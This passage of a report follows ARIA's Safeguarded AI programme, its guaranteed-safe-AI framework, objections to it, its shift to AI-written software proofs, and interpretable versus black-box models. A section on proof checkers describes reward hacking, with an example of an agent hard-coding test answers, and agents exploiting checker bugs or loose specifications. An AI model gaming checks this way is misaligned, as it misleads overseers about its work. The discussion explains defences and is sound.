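| Applications | £8.4m for a second phase | About 10 at first, then 2–4 | ARIA, Innovate UK Business Connect, Dalrymple |

These amounts add up to £48.5 million. The remaining £10.5 million had to pay for the first application projects, later theory work and a second phase of social research, among other things. Machine learning had the largest share, at almost a third of the programme's funding.

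ARIA's programme director leads the choice of projects. Experts from inside and outside the agency assess each proposal against published criteria, and the final selection also depends on how the projects fit together. For machine learning, ARIA looked at the team's technical ability, governance and security plans, and motivation, as well as the benefit to the UK. By June 2025 it had funded what it called "a handful of teams" to draft full proposals for the £18 million award, although anyone could apply.

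The winner of the award had to be a non-profit based in the UK, with a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. Companies and universities could not host the work, though they could set up a separate non-profit that would. In the call for the main award, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA required promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and allowed up to 40 pages for questions about the organisation but only 10 for technical ones.

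ARIA put so much weight on governance because a reliable method for making an AI system meet any specification would also work for a harmful one. Dalrymple therefore wanted to keep the machine-learning methods secret by default, but to make the platform open source so that countries could check each other's certificates.

The timetable was tight. The theory researchers had until September 2026 to deliver the finished language, and the software teams had until August or September 2027 to complete the platform. The application teams were due to deliver products or real trials by the end of 2027, which would have given them about four months with the completed platform. Much also depended on the single machine-learning award, and ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody if no team convinced it. It expected to announce its decision by December 2025, but changed its plans in November.

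### The framework behind the plan

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, including Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be a proof of perfect safety, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer runs for longer.

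The paper ranks the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
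| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attempts to make the system fail | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

ARIA aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4. At level 2, a machine-learning system writes the model and people test it against existing scientific models. At level 4, the model is a provably sound simplification of the laws of physics.

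ARIA aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9. Level 9 includes certificates like the hospital's. A level 7 verifier searches first where problems seem most likely, but would cover every case only if it ran forever. If it stopped after a week, nobody could say how much it had missed. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees require level 8 or above. The original plan had called for limits that were certain to hold, and Dalrymple added the weaker methods when he revised it. This made the programme easier to achieve, but a project could now meet the programme's terms without producing the kind of guarantee that distinguished the plan from ordinary testing.

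Dalrymple and colleagues expected some useful results early, even if the ambitious versions failed. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. These need only simple specifications and small world models.

### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly attacked the world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can describe precisely enough for a proof. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he writes, one would have to simulate its effects on a body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model,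 someone would have to measure the body's starting state in similar detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback, makes the same complaint about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says such proposals need something comparable to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

A reader of Dickson's essay replied that simulating a body was unnecessary because a synthesiser could refuse to make known pathogens. That works for pathogens on a list, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that would verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a fixed limit for any given sequence. For a new sequence, this requires the model of biology that Dickson says is missing, and their paper does not supply one.

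Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for people by describing a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. The proof then has to hold for every behaviour in the set. The hospital could allow for any pattern of demand up to some limit, without modelling its doctors' minds. This is a good approach where such a limit exists, but a wider set leaves less that anyone can prove. If demand had no limit, no ordering system could be guaranteed to prevent shortages. The problem is much worse for a chatbot, because its users can do almost anything with its answers.

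They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world. This is less convincing, because an AI system can cause harm by predicting the outcome of one plan that works, but a safety proof has to cover every way harm could occur.

Dickson's other main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software, but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission. He also argues that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money today, so the absence of one suggests that such proofs are impractical.

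Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them and monitors can check them. Dickson accepts that models can produce useful estimates of risk and objects mainly to calling them guarantees. ARIA's 1% would be guaranteed for the model, but for the real hospital it would be an estimate whose accuracy depends on how well the model represents the hospital.

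ARIA's criteria for choosing applications avoided the worst of these problems. Dalrymple wanted tasks that scientists already understood, that were not too sensitive to starting conditions, and that were difficult mainly because they had many interacting parts. An electricity grid fits this description well. Success there would be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that the method could control a general-purpose AI system dealing with people.

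A specification can also fail to rule out the harm it was meant to prevent. Dickson gives the example of a rule against false statements, which would allow a genuine photograph that misleads people because it appears out of context. Dalrymple's draft specification limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A grid controller could satisfy this rule and still fail to prevent a blackout that would have happened anyway.

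Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem. They note that "harm" has no sharp boundary, and that a measure which normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. They suggest using several specifications at once, writing rules stricter than necessary, and having AI systems look for cases where two proposed rules conflict. They add, fairly, that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. But an error in the specification matters more here because people may stop looking for problems once they have a proof.

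Even a perfect specification may limit what a system can do. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The result is not a strong objection to ARIA's plan, because ARIA wanted certificates for controllers with one narrow job, which don't have to match people at everything.

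The last objection is that verification takes too much work. The proof for the seL4 microkernel was many times longer than the program itself, and seL4 is tiny compared with a frontier model. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but thinks that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that AI systems could do most of the proving, and that later systems would take less work because they could reuse the same specifications and methods. They propose training a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it could become an expert at proofs while knowing little about the outside world.

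Dickson doubts that AI will help with the harder parts of the problem before the dangers arrive. AI may help more with proofs than with world models. Claude Code has already helped researchers build a leading verification tool in two months, so proofs may well come to require little labour. But a world model of a human body needs measurements that nobody has made, and a better theorem prover cannot provide them.

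## ARIA changes course, November 2025 to December 2026

ARIA never awarded the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning. It stopped the competition for the money in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. On 28 November Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

The award would have paid one team to give AI systems the skills that the gatekeeper plan needed, such as finding proofs. Dalrymple now expected frontier models to acquire many of those skills "by default". The last four or five had been more capable than he expected, and METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had found the same. He already thought he would probably reject every applicant. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

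By the end of 2026, general-purpose models were proving properties of widely used software, as Dalrymple had predicted. But the award would also have created a secure non-profit that kept its methods secret and trained controllers for physical systems, and better frontier models do not provide the secrecy or the controllers.

### The second cancellation and a new director

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its applications area, which had a planned budget of £8.4 million and would have tested verified AI controllers in the physical world. ARIA explained in its notice that these trials were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might hold back models with dangerous uses, which ARIA now considered false. A grid operator could still benefit from a verified controller, whatever chatbots are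 on sale, so the decision was largely about priorities, and ARIA thought cybersecurity needed its help more urgently. The first-phase projects would run to their planned end, and a few might get extensions.

Nora Ammann gave a third reason in May 2026, when she revised Dalrymple's thesis. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so ARIA would try to make society more resilient instead. ARIA thus abandoned the programme's main political aim. Ammann also moved the £18 million to the toolkit for writing and checking proofs.

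Ammann had helped run the programme since before its launch and became its director in early 2026, when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. ARIA's staff list still named her as Programme Director in mid-October. By 23 November her entry was gone from the programme page, though the page still carried the notice of her appointment and listed no other director. It is unclear whether she was still director at the end of the year.

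### A toolkit for AI agents

The new thesis is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can write software faster than people can review it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. She wants agents to produce a proof along with the code, so that a small trusted program can check the proof and people don't have to read every line.

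ARIA is paying for an open-source toolkit to make this possible on a large scale. Its theory teams are working on a common mathematical language for very different kinds of system. A power grid, for example, combines voltages that vary continuously, switches that are on or off, and demand that nobody can predict exactly. Engineers model each of these in a separate language, and a proof about the whole grid needs all of them. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

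The software teams are building a database for specifications, programs and proofs. It would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, and would not have to recheck everything after a change. Each agent could work on its own copy and merge the results later. If two agents' changes conflicted, the database would identify the requirement they had broken, whereas ordinary software tools only show which lines of text differ.

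People would mostly work on specifications and assumptions, using interfaces that show edge cases and counterexamples. ARIA's social researchers are also studying how a regulator can be sure that a proof applies to the version of the system on sale.

The gatekeeper plan would have used proofs to control a dangerous AI system. Most of the new work uses an AI system to write proofs that protect other software, and that AI system remains a black box.

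ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first application partly because results come faster there than in physical engineering and AI is making attacks cheaper. Cybersecurity also suits formal proof unusually well, because an attack over a network has to arrive as data and works by making a program do something its designers did not intend. ARIA argues in its call for proposals that if a proof confines the program to its specification, an attacker has no flaw left to exploit. Critics of the original plan had raised the problem of modelling human bodies and minds. Cybersecurity avoids this problem because people designed computers and can describe them much more completely.

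Even so, the description is hard to write, because manufacturers usually define a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and two chips can differ where the prose is ambiguous. The argument also doesn't cover phishing, badly configured systems, tampered supplies or physical leaks of information. ARIA cites estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that proof could prevent.

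### Why a proof checker is harder to deceive than a test suite

An AI system rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose an agent has to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (3, 5), (9, 2) and (4, 4). The agent could pass every test with a program that stores the answers 5, 9 and 4 for those pairs and returns 0 for all others. If more tests were added, the agent could store those answers too.

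A specification can cover every pair at once:

result ≥ *a* and result ≥ *b*, for all *a* and *b*

The cheating program returns 0 for the pair (1, 2), so no valid proof exists that it meets the specification. A correct program returns *a* if *a* ≥ *b*, and *b* otherwise. The proof covers both cases: if the result is *a*, it is at least *b*, and if the result is *b*, it is larger than *a*. As in the gatekeeper plan, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof, because the checker only confirms that each step follows from fixed rules.

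However, a program that returns |*a*| + |*b*| also satisfies this specification, because that sum is never smaller than either number. For the pair (3, 5) this program returns 8, so it is wrong even though its proof is valid. The specification must also require that the result equals *a* or *b*.

An agent that cannot get a false proof past the checker may therefore still exploit a careless specification. Large programs need far more conditions than this one, which makes a missing condition harder to notice. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft warn that developers who let AI write the specifications may gain a false sense of security. Klein was the lead author of the original paper on the verified microkernel seL4.

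Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, points out that trust also depends on the assumptions, such as that the hardware works. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

The proof checker is the last part that must be taken on trust. Agents that try huge numbers of proofs may come across any bug in the checker that lets a false proof through. ARIA's call therefore lists proof checkers among the software it wants teams to verify.

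### AI-written proofs of real software

When ARIA changed course, the evidence that language models could write software and prove it correct was mixed. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which ordinary language models had to write both a program and its proof. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks were much smaller than the software people depend on.

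Inc. Russia reports that in 2026 researchers used an AI tool to verify the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day, for under $500. Three specialists had previously needed five months for a similar task.

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported on a much bigger project with Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries that Google already tested by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 1.5 million per library.

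Claude started from the existing fuzz tests. Each test feeds inputs to one part of a library through an entry point and reports a failure if the program crashes. Claude generalised these tests into statements that the program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It proved such statements for 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Testing every input would be impractical, because there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible eight-byte files alone, and a computer that tried a million of them a second would need more than 500,000 years.

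The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which explains why years of fuzzing had missed it. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from a good result, but anyone with the proofs can check them in Rocq.

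Anthropic could use so many libraries because the specification "does not crash" suits almost any program. It is also weak, since a library that decompressed every file into the wrong data without crashing would satisfy it. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions that people run.

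In November, Google DeepMind proved a stronger property of a smaller piece of software: libsignal, the library behind Signal's encryption, compiled for the Arm processors that most phones use. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that people and AI agents first wrote a model of the processor and a specification of the cryptography. The agents then produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the protocol's mathematics, and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program matched the models. They flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

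The proof covered only parts of the Signal protocol and not the whole app, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, though Tom's Hardware calls the proof complete. The project took four weeks, helped by earlier proofs from the Signal Foundation, and DeepMind did not disclose the cost. The researchers also tried the method on older versions of Signal with known faults, and the proofs failed. This is reassuring about the specification, because one with gaps might have let the old faults through.

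Another experiment suggests that much still depends on the specification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, in each of which a program broke a rule it should have followed, by writing informal proofs that no program checked. It found 8 of them when it had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Some models could recall older bugs from their training data, which may have raised both scores but is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, likewise writes that software is harder than mathematics for these systems because somebody must first define how the program should behave, and designers cannot foresee everything that real users will do.

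The results appear to support Dalrymple's forecast about frontier models, but they are not evidence for ARIA's own toolkit, because Anthropic used Rocq and DeepMind used Lean, two checkers that existed long before the programme. ARIA is also a small funder in a field where the start-ups &Truth and Harmonic have raised $70 million and $295 million from investors. Its toolkit could add most in systems that involve chance and physical movement, but ARIA has postponed those applications.

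### Eight cybersecurity projects

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which would build and verify software, and one red team, which would attack it. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presented the call as a test of whether AI-written proofs were ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs. By mid-October ARIA had listed eight projects and gave their total funding as £22 million on its programme page. Its published figures don't fully explain where that money came from. Cancelling the second applications phase freed £8.4 million, and Ammann had already assigned the £18 million from machine learning to the toolkit.

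ARIA's summary describes the projects by what they protect and does not name the recipients. The targets range from software that confines AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The confinement software is closest to the original gatekeeper, but even when secure, it only limits what an agent can reach and does not guarantee that the agent acts safely within those limits.

One example in the call of the level of ambition ARIA had in mind concerns WireGuard, a widely used protocol for encrypted connections. Researchers have already verified parts of WireGuard itself, but not the separate software that decides which devices may connect to each other. A company relies on this software to cut off a dismissed employee's laptop. The team would prove that only authorised devices can discover and reach each resource, even as devices join, change their encryption keys and leave. It would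 assume that the encrypted connection works and that the system for issuing identities is trustworthy, so the proof would not cover an attacker who obtained a false identity.

Another example is SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. One bug in an SSH server program can expose millions of machines. A team could begin by verifying the parts that read incoming messages and check who is logging in, then work towards a complete replacement for existing SSH servers.

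Projects run in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building and proving something, the red team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for studying the results and choosing the next target. ARIA chose short sprints because nobody knows how quickly AI systems will improve, and a target that is too hard in October may be easy by spring. The first sprint was due to start on 1 September 2026, with the first attacks expected in mid-October and the second round in December.

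The red team has less time than the HACMS red team, which had six weeks for each attempt, but it can watch the software being built and use AI to prepare its attacks. ARIA expected it to deal with three to five blue teams at once. If one red team has to cover eight projects, each system will get much less attention unless ARIA has made the team larger. Fewer or weaker attacks would reduce the main protection against a specification that leaves something out.

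The blue teams typically have two to four people, but ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per sprint. The schedule has room for about seven sprints, so computing could take up half of an average award.

ARIA also wants people to use the results. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment or sale within a year of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or make the team release the software openly. More teams may still join. Innovate UK Business Connect listed another proposal deadline of 31 October 2026, and ARIA's funding page describes quarterly reviews.

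### What the programme has produced

ARIA first planned to fund 10 to 16 theory projects, but its June 2026 list shows 22. Their joint definition of the toolkit's language, a single document about as long as a dissertation, was originally due in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the projects as closed and at least eleven as active.

The theory has been published as separate papers. Ammann cites one by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) is about combining certificates, which are proofs that a system behaves as required. A Lyapunov function is a number that falls as a system settles, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, and it can serve as a certificate that the system is stable. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the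 proof for each part of a system assumes something about the neighbouring parts, and the proofs for those parts must show that the assumption holds. An engineer might then certify the parts of a power grid separately, which should be much easier than finding one proof for the whole grid.

CatColab is a website where people can build formal models together. It comes from the Topos Institute, and Topos Research UK leads one of ARIA's theory projects. CatColab is more than a paper, since anyone can open the site. But Ammann lists it only as further reading and names no organisation that relies on it, so "prototype" is the fairest grade.

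Nine teams, two of them led by Oxford, worked on the first phase of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). This phase was for groundwork, such as models and plans, in fields including the power grid, supply chains and driving. ARIA's programme page describes the SAILS project in the most detail. SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, studies the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in drug supply, built a library of mathematical models and chose the most promising uses for verified AI. It is now working with companies to build and test them. The interviews are useful evidence about what a specification should contain, but they don't show that an AI system can manage the supply safely.

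Galois, which worked on both HACMS and Assured Autonomy, is developing a benchmark called Metron with the Kestrel Institute and the company Kry10. Metron will measure how well AI systems reason formally about code and where they fail. Anthropic and DeepMind chose their own targets, so the benchmark could help show whether their results extend to other software.

| Output | Grade at the end of 2026 |
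|---|---|
| Theory projects, including the work of Capucci and Myers | Papers |
| CatColab | Prototype, open to the public |
| Supply chains (SAILS) | Prototype models, with trials in preparation |
| Power grid and driving | Early research |
| Metron | Benchmark in development |
| Database and interfaces for the toolkit | In development |
| Eight cybersecurity projects | In development |

Nothing in the table is yet a tool in regular use or a deployed system, partly because the cybersecurity teams had been working for only four months by the end of the year.

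The programme still has to finish by the end of 2027. By then ARIA expects a definition of the common language, a working open-source toolkit and verified security software that has survived repeated attacks. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the blue teams finish in November 2027, and the software teams' contracts run for 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 months on whether to continue.

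Ammann defines success during the programme as credible demonstrations on important systems and the toolkit that made them possible. She expects other people to produce the most valuable applications later. ARIA still lists Dalrymple's original examples, such as power grids and clinical trials, as possible demonstrations. But without the second applications phase, these would have to come from first-phase teams that receive extensions, or from a further call that ARIA is considering for 2027.

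## Has the gap with black-box deep learning narrowed?

ARIA now pays for proofs about ordinary software, and the AI systems that write those proofs are themselves black boxes. Whether readable models have come closer to matching black boxes depends, in 2026, mostly on the data. On tables of meaningful numbers, readable models perform nearly as well as the methods that were standard when DARPA's Explainable AI programme ended, but newer black boxes outperform both. On photographs, a readable model may lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy or more than ten. Among language models, one method carries only a small penalty, according to the company behind it, while another needs at least a hundred times as much computing.

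### Tables: the leaders moved

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is the usual readable entrant in these comparisons. Microsoft Research developed it, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). An EBM learns a separate curve for each feature, plus grids for some pairs of features, and adds up the readings:

*score* = *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(missed payments) + *f*₁₂(income, missed payments) + …

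Suppose the loan applicant earns £30,000 and has missed two payments. If the EBM's income curve is at +0.4 for £30,000, its missed-payments curve is at −0.9 for two, and the interaction between them adds nothing, her score is −0.5. She can see whether earning £35,000 would help by following the income curve to that point, which she could not learn from a SHAP value.

TabArena is a public benchmark that compares such models with black boxes. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose its 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 that earlier studies had used. EBM's own authors supplied the range of settings to try, so the comparison should be fair to it. The benchmark borrows the Elo rating from chess. If one method's rating is *d* points higher than another's, it should win on this share of datasets:

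*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The latest ratings are in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which lists 99 entries, including the paper's own model. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines the measure in the last column as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the entry's, averaged over datasets.

| Method | Type | Rating | Expected wins against EBM | How much lower the best method's error was |
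|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,476 | 78% | 15.1% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | Many trees voting | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

LightGBM combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It beats EBM on most datasets, but not by much. On a dataset where the best method made 80 errors in 1,000 cases, these averages would mean about 97 errors for LightGBM and 101 for EBM. Rudin's claim that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on such data still looks reasonable when the complex method is boosted trees.

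EBM looks weaker against tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks trained once, often on artificial tables. Given a new table, they read the rows with known answers and predict the rest without further training. In the same illustration, Kumo-Tabular would make about 84 errors. Of the 16 models that TabArena included at its launch in 2025, the highest-rated now is RealMLP, 221 points above EBM. Kumo-Tabular is 703 points above EBM, so the gap between the best readable model and the best black box has grown on this benchmark.

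Elo ratings can make a small but consistent lead look large. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the tabular foundation model TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for the boosted-tree method XGBoost. *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual advantage over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. A gain of that size might still be valuable to a lender. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a later version of TabPFN predicted loan defaults better than the boosted-tree method CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets.

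EBM did better on other collections of data. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), it ranked above XGBoost on the regression problems, where the task is to predict a quantity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, led in regression, but no method led consistently in classification. A bank choosing a readable model for yes-or-no decisions therefore has to test several on its own records.

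Foundation models may also help improve readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions* describes a method that uses a foundation model to find which combinations of features matter, then adds them to an additive model. The added combinations improved the model's predictions but made it harder to read, because nobody can draw the joint effect of four features as a curve.

### Photographs: what the named concepts contribute

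A concept bottleneck model bases its decision on scores for named concepts. To decide whether a picture shows a lorry, it might score the picture for "wheels", "cab" and "flatbed", then add up the scores. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared such models with plain classifiers that used the same image network. A second network, trained on pictures and text together, supplied the concept scores used to train the bottleneck models.

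| Photographs | Image network | Source of concept scores | Plain classifier | Concept model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.56% | 96.14% | 0.42 |
| 100 kinds of object | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 91.30% | 90.12% | 1.18 |
| 100 kinds of object | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 91.30% | 85.47% | 5.83 |
| 365 kinds of place | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 47.33% | 35.44% | 11.89 |

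The loss on places is large, though part of it may come from SAIL, which also did worse than SigLIP on objects. Places are probably harder to describe with a list of concepts as well. Wheels and a cab suggest a lorry, but an office and a classroom can contain nearly the same things.

High accuracy does not show that a concept model uses its concepts. Suppose an image network summarises each picture in two numbers, *p* and *q*, and the best test for a lorry is 3*p* + *q*. The concept layer calculates *p* + *q* for "wheels" and *p* − *q* for "flatbed". The final layer can then recover the original test exactly:

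2(*p* + *q*) + (*p* − *q*) = 3*p* + *q*

The concepts' names play no part in this sum. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and separately with vocabulary from Roman law, and the models still recognised over 85% of the objects. Several influential designs have this fault. The remedy was a ReLU inside the part of the model that computes the concepts, which prevents the final layer from undoing the calculation. With that change, random words cut accuracy on objects by about 25 points. The figures in the table come from the corrected design, though Tapli and colleagues warn that their training method, which copies the plain classifier's answers, may let information bypass the concepts in other ways.

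Much of the apparent progress in readable models' accuracy may be progress in the black boxes underneath them. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, 2026) lists two concept models from 2023 that score 67.5% and 72.1% on the standard ImageNet photographs, and one from 2025 that scores 83.7%. But the 2025 model uses a newer type of image network. LaBo, the 2023 model with 72.1%, scores 84.0% in Tapli and colleagues' comparison, probably because that figure comes from a stronger image network.

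Accuracy also depends on how many concepts a person has to read. When *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) limited the number to about 30, the standard model was the most accurate on every dataset. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a better result. Its model, using a small set of selected concepts, matched the black box on most of six datasets, beat it on flowers, and came within two points of it on dogs and skin lesions. Neither design lets a person read how the model recognises a concept, which was also the weak point of the Dallas team's models for DARPA.

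Prototype networks explain a decision by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. For example, a network might identify a bird as a cardinal because its crest looks like one in a training picture. The evidence for these networks is weaker. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists four designs that identify 74.7% to 85.5% of birds correctly, but doesn't compare them with a standard network. It also reports a prototype that confused heads with wings. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) does include a standard network, which scored 93.7% against 97.8% for its prototype network. But the researchers had built the artificial task around the kind of rule their network was designed to find, and an ordinary prototype network scored only 68.5%.

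### Language models built to be read

Language is the hardest case for readable models, because a large language model does thousands of different tasks and spreads most concepts over many internal units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which most connections were zero. After each training step, they kept only the strongest connections in each block of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one connection in 1,000 remained. They then chose 20 simple Python coding tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do each one.

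One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it. The model does this with two units and an attention head, a component that copies information from one place in the text to another. The first unit detects an opening mark, and the second records whether it is single or double. The attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across the 20 tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, a kind of evidence that DARPA's network dissection lacked.

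Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that this averaging should fail on long lists. In a simplified version, one opening bracket among four symbols averages 0.25, while two among 20 average 0.10, so the more deeply nested list gives the weaker signal. When they tested long lists, the model made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts an unknown failure in another system is much more useful than a map of which symbols mattered.

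Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections. They write that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could make sense of many single connections in sparse models, but far fewer in ordinary ones.

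A start-up called Guide Labs claims a much lower price. Its model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). Most of the model is an ordinary transformer. Just before it chooses its words, a special layer splits the result into named concepts and an unnamed remainder. The score of each possible word is then an exact sum:

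*score* = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of the remainder

The company got the names from a system it built to label text with more than 33,000 concepts. Only this last step is readable, as with Oregon State's reward bars.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, reports that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of readability on performance, because the models also differ in data and computing. In a better test, the researchers trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing, and found that the layer added a small, fixed penalty. The senior researcher, Julius Adebayo, tested saliency maps in 2018 by scrambling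 networks.

An online forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a layer to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this, since a concept with a large contribution changes the score. But it doesn't guarantee that the label describes the contribution accurately, since Tapli and colleagues' random strings also fed into an exact sum. An outside group could repeat that test on Steerling by training a version with scrambled labels and checking whether it performs just as well.

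### How the laboratories explain their models

Laboratories train ordinary models and then study them, and none builds its leading model from readable parts. They do most of this research themselves because few outsiders can see inside the systems they sell. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. The results are still post-hoc explanations, though they draw on much more information than LIME or RISE do.

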